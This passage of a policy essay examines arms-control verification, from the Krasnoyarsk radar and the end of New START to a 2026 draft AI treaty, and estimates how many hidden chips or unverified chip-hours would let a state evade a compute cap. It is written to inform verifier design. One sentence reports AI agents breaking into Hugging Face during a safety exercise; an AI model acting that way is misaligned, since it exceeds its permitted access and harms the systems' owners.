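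Dewey and Spring allowed that a treaty could be acceptable if it passed strict tests, but better inspections would not answer Trachtenberg's objection. His argument explains why agreements between rivals are difficult, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union were still opponents when they destroyed a whole class of missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Rivals can both prefer to eliminate a particular weapon even when they disagree about almost everything else.

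### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the clearest case in the Soviet record. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar inland might also guide defensive missiles. The Soviet Union built this one in Siberia where, according to Dewey, it was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory.

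American satellites found the radar in mid-1983. Dewey says it had gone undetected for about 18 months because US intelligence concentrated on a few strategically important areas and did not know to look there. In January 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and maintained this for years. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty.

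The strict school is right that the radar was a deliberate breach, that thousands of people worked on it, and that the Soviet government lied about it for more than five years. But the United States found it before it was finished, and it never went into service. Former Soviet officials later said that the military had chosen the inland site largely because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the Soviet Union was willing to break the treaty for convenience, which reflects badly on its respect for rules but is weak evidence that it was planning a nationwide missile defence.

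The 9M729 is a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The INF Treaty banned such missiles if their range was between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it allowed a state to test a missile with that range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had used this exception. It first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test might look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

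US officials said flight tests began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly as far as 500 kilometres, and it has never admitted a violation. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

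The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after the agreed thirteen years, so American intelligence had to find the missile without them. Inspectors might have missed it anyway, since they had no right to search wherever they liked. The case still supports the strict school's demand that checks last as long as the rule they protect. It also shows how long a party can benefit from a breach after its rival has discovered it, a problem that better detection does not solve.

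### The end of New START

Russia's breach of New START differed because a state cannot refuse an inspection in secret. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START)* (2021). The United States and Russia agreed to pause them in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to work, according to *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*, by the Russian news outlet RBC. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes.

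On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia would resume implementation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms control talks included France and Britain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures, including withholding American data.

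Each January the State Department had to tell Congress whether Russia was complying. The Arms Control Association and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported its conclusions for 2023, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* reported those for 2024. The 2025 conclusions appear in the report itself (U.S. State Department, 2025), and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* includes a longer quotation.

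| Report | What Russia had withheld | What the State Department concluded about the 1,550-warhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Inspections | Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, and any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| January 2024 | Inspections, data and notifications | Russia had probably not exceeded the limit |
| January 2025 | Inspections, data and notifications | Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but may have gone over the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of 2024 |

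The department could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, because Russia was openly refusing its obligations on inspections and data. It could still estimate the size of the Russian force, and in January 2025 it had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limit by a large amount, but it could not tell whether Russia had exceeded it slightly. Someone who wants to catch only militarily significant breaches could accept that result for the time being, but a strict verifier could not, because the United States no longer knew whether Russia was keeping the treaty's central rule.

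The estimates were also likely to get worse. In 2023 the department warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" if Russia kept refusing verification, as quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. Analysts could work forward from the last full data exchange for a while, but those data became less reliable with every missile that Russia replaced or modified.

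In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Yeaw said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement and that the United States was no longer bound.

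American officials gave Russia's record as one reason for letting New START expire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Russia had violated the treaty for years before the suspension. According to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rubio also wanted a treaty that covered China, and Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Perfect Russian compliance would not have resolved either objection, so concerns about verification only partly explain why the treaty expired.

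No treaty has replaced New START. In August 2026, six months after it expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the United States and Russia as living without arms control, with no talks under way. Blinova (2026) said in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but a statement of that kind sets no limit to verify.

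### The reply from defenders of arms control

Defenders of these treaties answer that the strict school's list omits most of what happened. Russia and the United States both reported meeting New START's central limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia declared 1,444 warheads, below the limit of 1,550. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) repeats the declared figure, which American inspectors could test by visiting missile bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that even after the suspension, successive State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits.

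They also point out that the United States detected the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729. This is reassuring about large buildings and missiles that need flight tests, but it can't settle the wider argument, because a list of known breaches includes only those that were discovered. For years, such a list would have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden under a treaty without inspections.

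Governments can also disagree about whether a party has a bad record. Russia has accused the United States of exceeding New START's limits by 101 launchers and bombers. Most of these were 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52H bombers that Washington had stopped counting because it considered them converted, but Moscow did not accept the conversions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one of the US State Department's annual reports on other countries' compliance for offering little evidence. If each government sets the standard by its own account of the other's record, each may conclude that the other is a cheat.

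The strongest practical reply is that ending a treaty because the checks are poor makes the loss of information permanent. In its January 2025 report, the State Department said that Russia's failure to send notifications had deprived it of "a principal means" of learning about the weapons Russia was eliminating or converting. A strict verifier can answer that Moscow stopped providing the information as soon as that suited it, so no government should have planned its defences around it. That is a good reason to keep forces in reserve and maintain independent intelligence, but a weaker reason to give up inspections while the other side still allows them.

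### A draft AI treaty that assumes distrust

Researchers at MIRI took distrust as their starting point for the draft AI treaty they published in November 2025. They expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same about China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have those two governments lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The main limits are these:

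| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training | 10²² FLOP or less | Allowed without a report |
| Owning a group of connected or co-located chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

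The draft's highest training limit is low even by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times that limit. The researchers chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. They call their figures best guesses, and the draft lets a technical body change them or make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

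The chip limit is meant to support the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval, but a forbidden run would take much longer.

Several other clauses reflect the strict school's ideas, although the draft applies them to every party, not only to those with a bad record. Unauthorised AI development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a violator could not use an innocent purpose as a defence. When a training run needs approval, both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give it in writing. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable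 its large chip clusters. New START had no such requirement, and Russia kept all its missiles when it stopped cooperating.

### Switching off what nobody can check

The draft's strictest rule covers chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The technical body would assess whether cameras, power measurements, on-site inspectors and other methods gave enough assurance that a facility was not doing forbidden work. If they did not, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments would keep confirming that the chips stayed off.

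The draft treaty reverses the approach of the SALT negotiators, who left warheads uncounted because they could not check them. It requires activity that nobody can check to stop, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the owner of the chips. The rule also makes inspection easier. Working out what a running chip is computing may be very hard, but inspectors could notice from the power use if an idle hall of 100,000 H100s restarted. Each chip uses about 700 watts at full load, so the hall would use about 70 megawatts before cooling.

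The cost could be high. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s are worth about $3 billion. The researchers think secure monitoring devices built into chips may be two to five years away, and AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a facility that had to wait for the devices could lose much of its value. Its customers would have to find computing power elsewhere. Continuous on-site inspection could keep many facilities running in the meantime, but it would expose more secrets. The researchers acknowledge that their plan would also mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead and hurting industry and financial markets. They accept this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.

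The draft would allow foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence data centres and rely more on automated checks there. Less access makes it harder to establish what the chips are doing, so these sites are among the most likely to fail the test that leads to a shutdown. If the technical body relaxed the test for them, it would create an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. The researchers recognise that unequal treatment could also make the agreement look unfair.

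Enforcement has the weakness that Spring saw in the test ban. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a decision to switch off their own chips. A challenge inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this and, as a last resort, permits sabotage or military strikes against a facility if there is credible evidence of a forbidden project there. A country that cheated therefore could not rely entirely on its veto for protection, but a dispute over ambiguous evidence could end in an attack.

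Another objection is that tracking chips and AI scientists would give governments powers they could abuse. The researchers reply that a company or state in sole control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more. The opposite objection is that the draft may be too lenient, because it leaves the chips intact. A state that openly broke the agreement could switch them back on and might build a dangerous system before anyone stopped it. Destroying the chips would give other states much more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more if chip factories also closed, but it would end the AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

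The researchers concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their plan depends on both governments coming to believe that superintelligence would threaten them whoever built it. Trachtenberg doubts that the United States and China share enough interests for any meaningful limit, and if he is right, Beijing is unlikely to accept inspectors inside its data centres. If the researchers are right, each government would have less reason to cheat, and the strict checks would mainly protect against a leader who thought the danger exaggerated or believed his own country could control superintelligence.

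## The view that agreements can work with little inspection

MIRI's draft AI treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres. If Beijing refused to let them in, it might be hiding a violation, as a strict verifier would suspect, or protecting information that the treaty does not cover and a rival could use. Some scholars therefore argue that demanding more inspection can make an agreement impossible. A separate argument is that some promises are worth having without any checks, because a state would gain little by breaking them or because the danger is an accident that neither side wants.

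### A minimum and a maximum for inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could save much of that money by agreeing on the balance of power an arms race would produce and skipping the race. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival inspect whatever it wanted.

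To explain why states rarely do so, they built a model with two states. One could develop a new weapon, and the other, the monitor, wants to stop it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The monitor either acts against its rival, by attacking or by building up its own forces, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing.
2. The rival decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
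3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. The investment costs money and may fail.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of the weapon. If it fails, the monitor may still detect the attempt, and has a better chance with inspectors in place.

A deal in this model is a promise not to arm in exchange for better offers, which stop if the monitor catches a breach. A deal without inspectors can hold if

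δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose. S is what the deal saves by avoiding war or an arms race, so it is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The cheater loses S if the weapon succeeds (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

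In an invented example, the deal saves 10 units, the weapon would be worth 50, and each attempt costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. With δ close to 1, the temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10, which reaches 4 when τ is one third. If the monitor's satellites and spies already have a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If the chance is only 20 per cent, they need an open deal, in which the rival admits inspectors or otherwise helps the monitor.

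Inspectors may learn where a state's air defences are weak or which of its bases matter most, and the monitoring state may then gain more by attacking or out-arming its rival than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections must therefore meet a second condition to hold. What the monitor could gain by exploiting the inspections, plus what its rival could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, must not exceed what the deal is worth to both.

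In the example, suppose the monitor would turn on its rival once inspections gave it more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. Any level of inspection between about one third and 60 per cent would then support a deal. If each visit gave away more, and the monitor would turn at 25 per cent, no level would work, even though both states would be better off with a deal. (In the full model, inspections that shift the balance of power also move the minimum, which this example ignores.)

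Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the monitor no worse placed to respond to a breach than it would have been without a deal, and both sides would save money in the meantime. But in their model the monitor never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest number of false alarms would not change the results, but a large number would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms could be a serious problem for AI, where inspectors might often mistake permitted work for a forbidden training run.

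Coe and Vaynman also think a limit of 100 nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because in their model a secret weapon is worth more to a cheater when its rival has none. This is an exception to the rule that a complete ban is easier to check than a limit.

How much inspectors learn by accident depends on the rule they are checking and the country they visit. They would visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants to check a ban on producing fissile material, but many military bases to check a ban on assembling it into weapons, because assembly is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. A country with a free press and privately owned plants also has less to lose from a visit than one where the army owns the plants and the government hides the state of the economy.

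### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and destroy its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The United States was encouraging coups against him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

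American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Still, the case shows that obstruction does not prove a state is hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go further and say that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive ones and the 2003 war would not have happened. They are too confident, because the American government may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors reported. Under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential palaces. The inspectors found no active weapons programme, but the United States invaded the following March.

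Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long from "one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because conscripts could return to the ranks and factories could switch from civil aircraft to bombers.

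Inspection could have helped, and Allied officials had already used it to supervise German disarmament after 1919. France wanted inspectors for any wider agreement, but Britain refused them because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty described this shortage as the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and British ministers feared that inspections would show France the promise was worthless. A government may therefore want to hide weakness as well as strength, even from its friends.

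The superpowers recognised early that inspections could expose their own secrets. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA study which found that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union usually refused inspectors. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

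Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 because neither side would accept the inspections that a freeze seemed to need. SALT I succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to spy satellites that had made inspectors unnecessary. For the INF Treaty, the United States gave up its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. American negotiators proposed a sensor outside a single Soviet factory, to show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Both governments now thought inspections less dangerous, and they signed a treaty that allowed them.

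The three arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the danger of inspection may not have caused all of that spending. Japan and Germany abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s because their politics had changed, and better-designed inspections would not have prevented that.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the conflict by reporting only whether a state was complying. But a state might doubt the inspector's neutrality, given the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq. Better sensors outside a country's borders would also help by reducing the need for visits. Negotiators can exclude the most sensitive places from inspection, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, by Coe and Vaynman's account, none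 of military bases.

### Where AI chips belong

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this conflict worst. They note that nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so that alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. They sort technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. They classified 24 military technologies this way, some of which changed category over time.

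| Military and civilian uses are | The technology has | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of checking |
| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
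| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Nuclear power and satellites show why the second property matters. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors must go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, and West Germany accepted inspections in the late 1960s despite worrying about industrial espionage. Satellites, by contrast, were used throughout the armed forces and the economy by the 1980s. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators asked for the American Space Shuttle to be on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban and that inspections might disclose too much.

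Vaynman and Volpe call the last row of the table the "dead zone". The evidence for it is suggestive but limited, because only five technologies fall there and the same two scholars developed the theory and classified the cases. They explain the success of SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. They argue that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still used large surface pads, so analysts could tell them apart whether or not satellites had improved. The move to silos and better satellites probably both helped.

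They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may look the same as a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and armies and companies will use AI for so many things that giving inspectors access would reveal a great deal.

They did not classify AI chips, because they excluded microprocessors and other components that are not themselves weapons. The chips also seem to belong in the dead zone when judged by the two properties. The same H100s can train a chatbot or a system that selects military targets, and one data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry.

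A compute cap could avoid part of this difficulty by applying to every use, military or civilian, because inspectors who only count chips do not need to know what they are for. Large clusters are expensive, come from few suppliers and use a lot of power, so counting them is somewhat like counting battleships. Limiting training runs is harder, because inspectors would have to examine machines that hold customers' data and developers' trade secrets, unless instruments can confirm what the chips are doing without revealing those secrets.

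Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments should agree on how to behave instead of on what they may own. Other governments can see the effects of an attack without inspecting the machine that carried it out, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest test of the view that an agreement can work without inspection. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

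The United States accepted these terms partly because it thought it was giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

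The Soviet breach weakens the argument that a treaty needs no checks if breaking it gains little. American officials had judged that the weapons were of little value to the United States, but the Soviet leadership evidently valued them more. The breach also weakens Spring's point that a treaty without inspections at least misleads nobody, because Western governments knew that nobody was checking and still did not see how large the programme was. A defender can say that the breach doesn't seem to have changed the balance of power during the Cold War, when both sides had thousands of nuclear warheads, but people in Sverdlovsk died even though nobody had used the weapons.

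Inspectors might not have solved the problem, because factories for vaccines and for biological weapons can use much of the same equipment. Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They say the convention supports their theory even though states reached an agreement, because its lack of verification makes it flawed. The convention is flawed in that way, but their theory is hard to disprove if both missing and weak agreements count as support for it.

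The United States later turned down chances to add inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who say Washington did so in the 1990s mainly to protect its own defensive research. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that the measures would expose government and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that an agreement can be worth keeping even when a party breaks it. In their view, each state needs to believe that the other also benefits, but does not need to trust it to comply. Syria's use of chemical weapons, for example, did not lead many other states to use them. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia broke some of the treaty's rules, but the flights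 still gave the United States useful information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, and photographs it could share without exposing its own intelligence sources. These benefits are good reasons to keep imperfect checks, but they offer less support for a treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave its members almost nothing to look at.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

Unchecked promises have a better record when they aim to prevent accidents. War on the Rocks (2026) defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between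 their ships and aircraft at sea. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act eventually led to the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe and beyond exchange information about their armed forces.

Rules for preventing collisions at sea need little inspection because neither navy wants a collision to start a war, and a captain can see at once if the other ship ignores the rules. Hotlines also need little, because a state that stays silent in a crisis adds to its own danger. The ban on biological weapons was harder to rely on without inspection, since a cheater could hope to gain and could hide its laboratories.

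The benefit of communication between rival states is hard to measure, because nobody can count the wars it prevented. Communication also does little to stop a deliberate act. In October 2016, President Obama used a US-Russian channel to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, but much of it had already taken place. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document.

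### The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have taken a similar approach to AI. After Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel.

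Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely reason for the US and Chinese governments to contact each other would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) from one country breaking into computers in the other. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If a similar intrusion happened between the two countries, the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. Triolo said each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Without domestic reporting, even an honest government might not disclose an incident because it did not know about it.

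On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

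Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version could leave smaller operations to machines. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in five seconds might satisfy both.

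Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Neither government has announced a limit on chips, training runs or models, or any way to verify one. The United States does restrict China's computing power, but through its own export rules. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

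Supporters of the dialogue think the relationship allows only modest steps. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the two governments could achieve, though talking could help each understand the risks. According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-generated intelligence report brought the two countries close to war in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. If that is right, a quick way to check a claim with the other side could matter a great deal, even while both continue to build more powerful systems.

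The objection to these measures is that they don't restrain anyone. War on the Rocks acknowledges that the dialogue would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power, and warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. A government under pressure to limit AI could point to the talks as evidence that it was acting.

This objection applies more strongly to the promise of human control than to the incident channel. A warning about a runaway agent can help both countries, and a government that hides a serious incident risks being blamed for an attack. Handing military decisions to a machine may bring an advantage and is hard for a rival to detect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He supports the understanding but thinks that without clearly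 defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations. An unchecked compute cap would have the same weakness, since a secret training run could bring a large advantage and might cause no visible incident.

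## How large a breach of a compute cap would matter, and how soon it must be caught

A secret training run matters only if it is large enough to change someone's security, and nobody knows how large that is. This threshold matters to the verifier because a cheater would need tens of thousands of chips to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months, but only a few hundred to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the same time. People who agree on how much risk to accept may therefore still disagree about how much checking a compute cap needs.

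### From chips to FLOP

The work done in a training run is

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second, which is its peak speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a share of their peak speed. This share is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for an H100 in a large run. At that rate, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes roughly 32,000 chips. A cheater who can wait longer needs fewer chips. For example, 750 chips running for a year do about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that total.

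The same formula shows what a cheater could do with chips the verifier has missed:

| H100s missed | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 50,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier could miss 1,000 chips for years without much harm. Missing 50,000, only about 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, would allow a run that exceeds the cap within two months. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even 1,000 missed chips would allow a forbidden run within a month.

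These times could be overestimates. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation in its cost estimates. A cheater who achieved that would get 2.5 times as much work from the same chips.

A country can also hide computing on chips it has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a data centre should account for enough of its chips' time that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. A country with a million declared H100s has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so even if a verifier accounted for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 88 million would be enough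 for the run.

### Setting the threshold without the data

The developers of the leading closed models have not published how much compute they used to train their 2026 models, so any threshold meant to fall just above or below those models rests on outsiders' estimates. Researchers have firmer figures for some models whose weights anyone can download. MIRI's draft puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

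Trends are a poor substitute for the missing figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but also that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which it beats on a range of tests. An outsider who assumed the better model had used more compute would probably have been wrong.

### Why the significant quantity shrinks

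Eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as significant, will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is now. But 10²⁵ FLOP will probably train a better model next year than it does today, because developers keep improving their algorithms and data. Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability, and their estimates differ widely.

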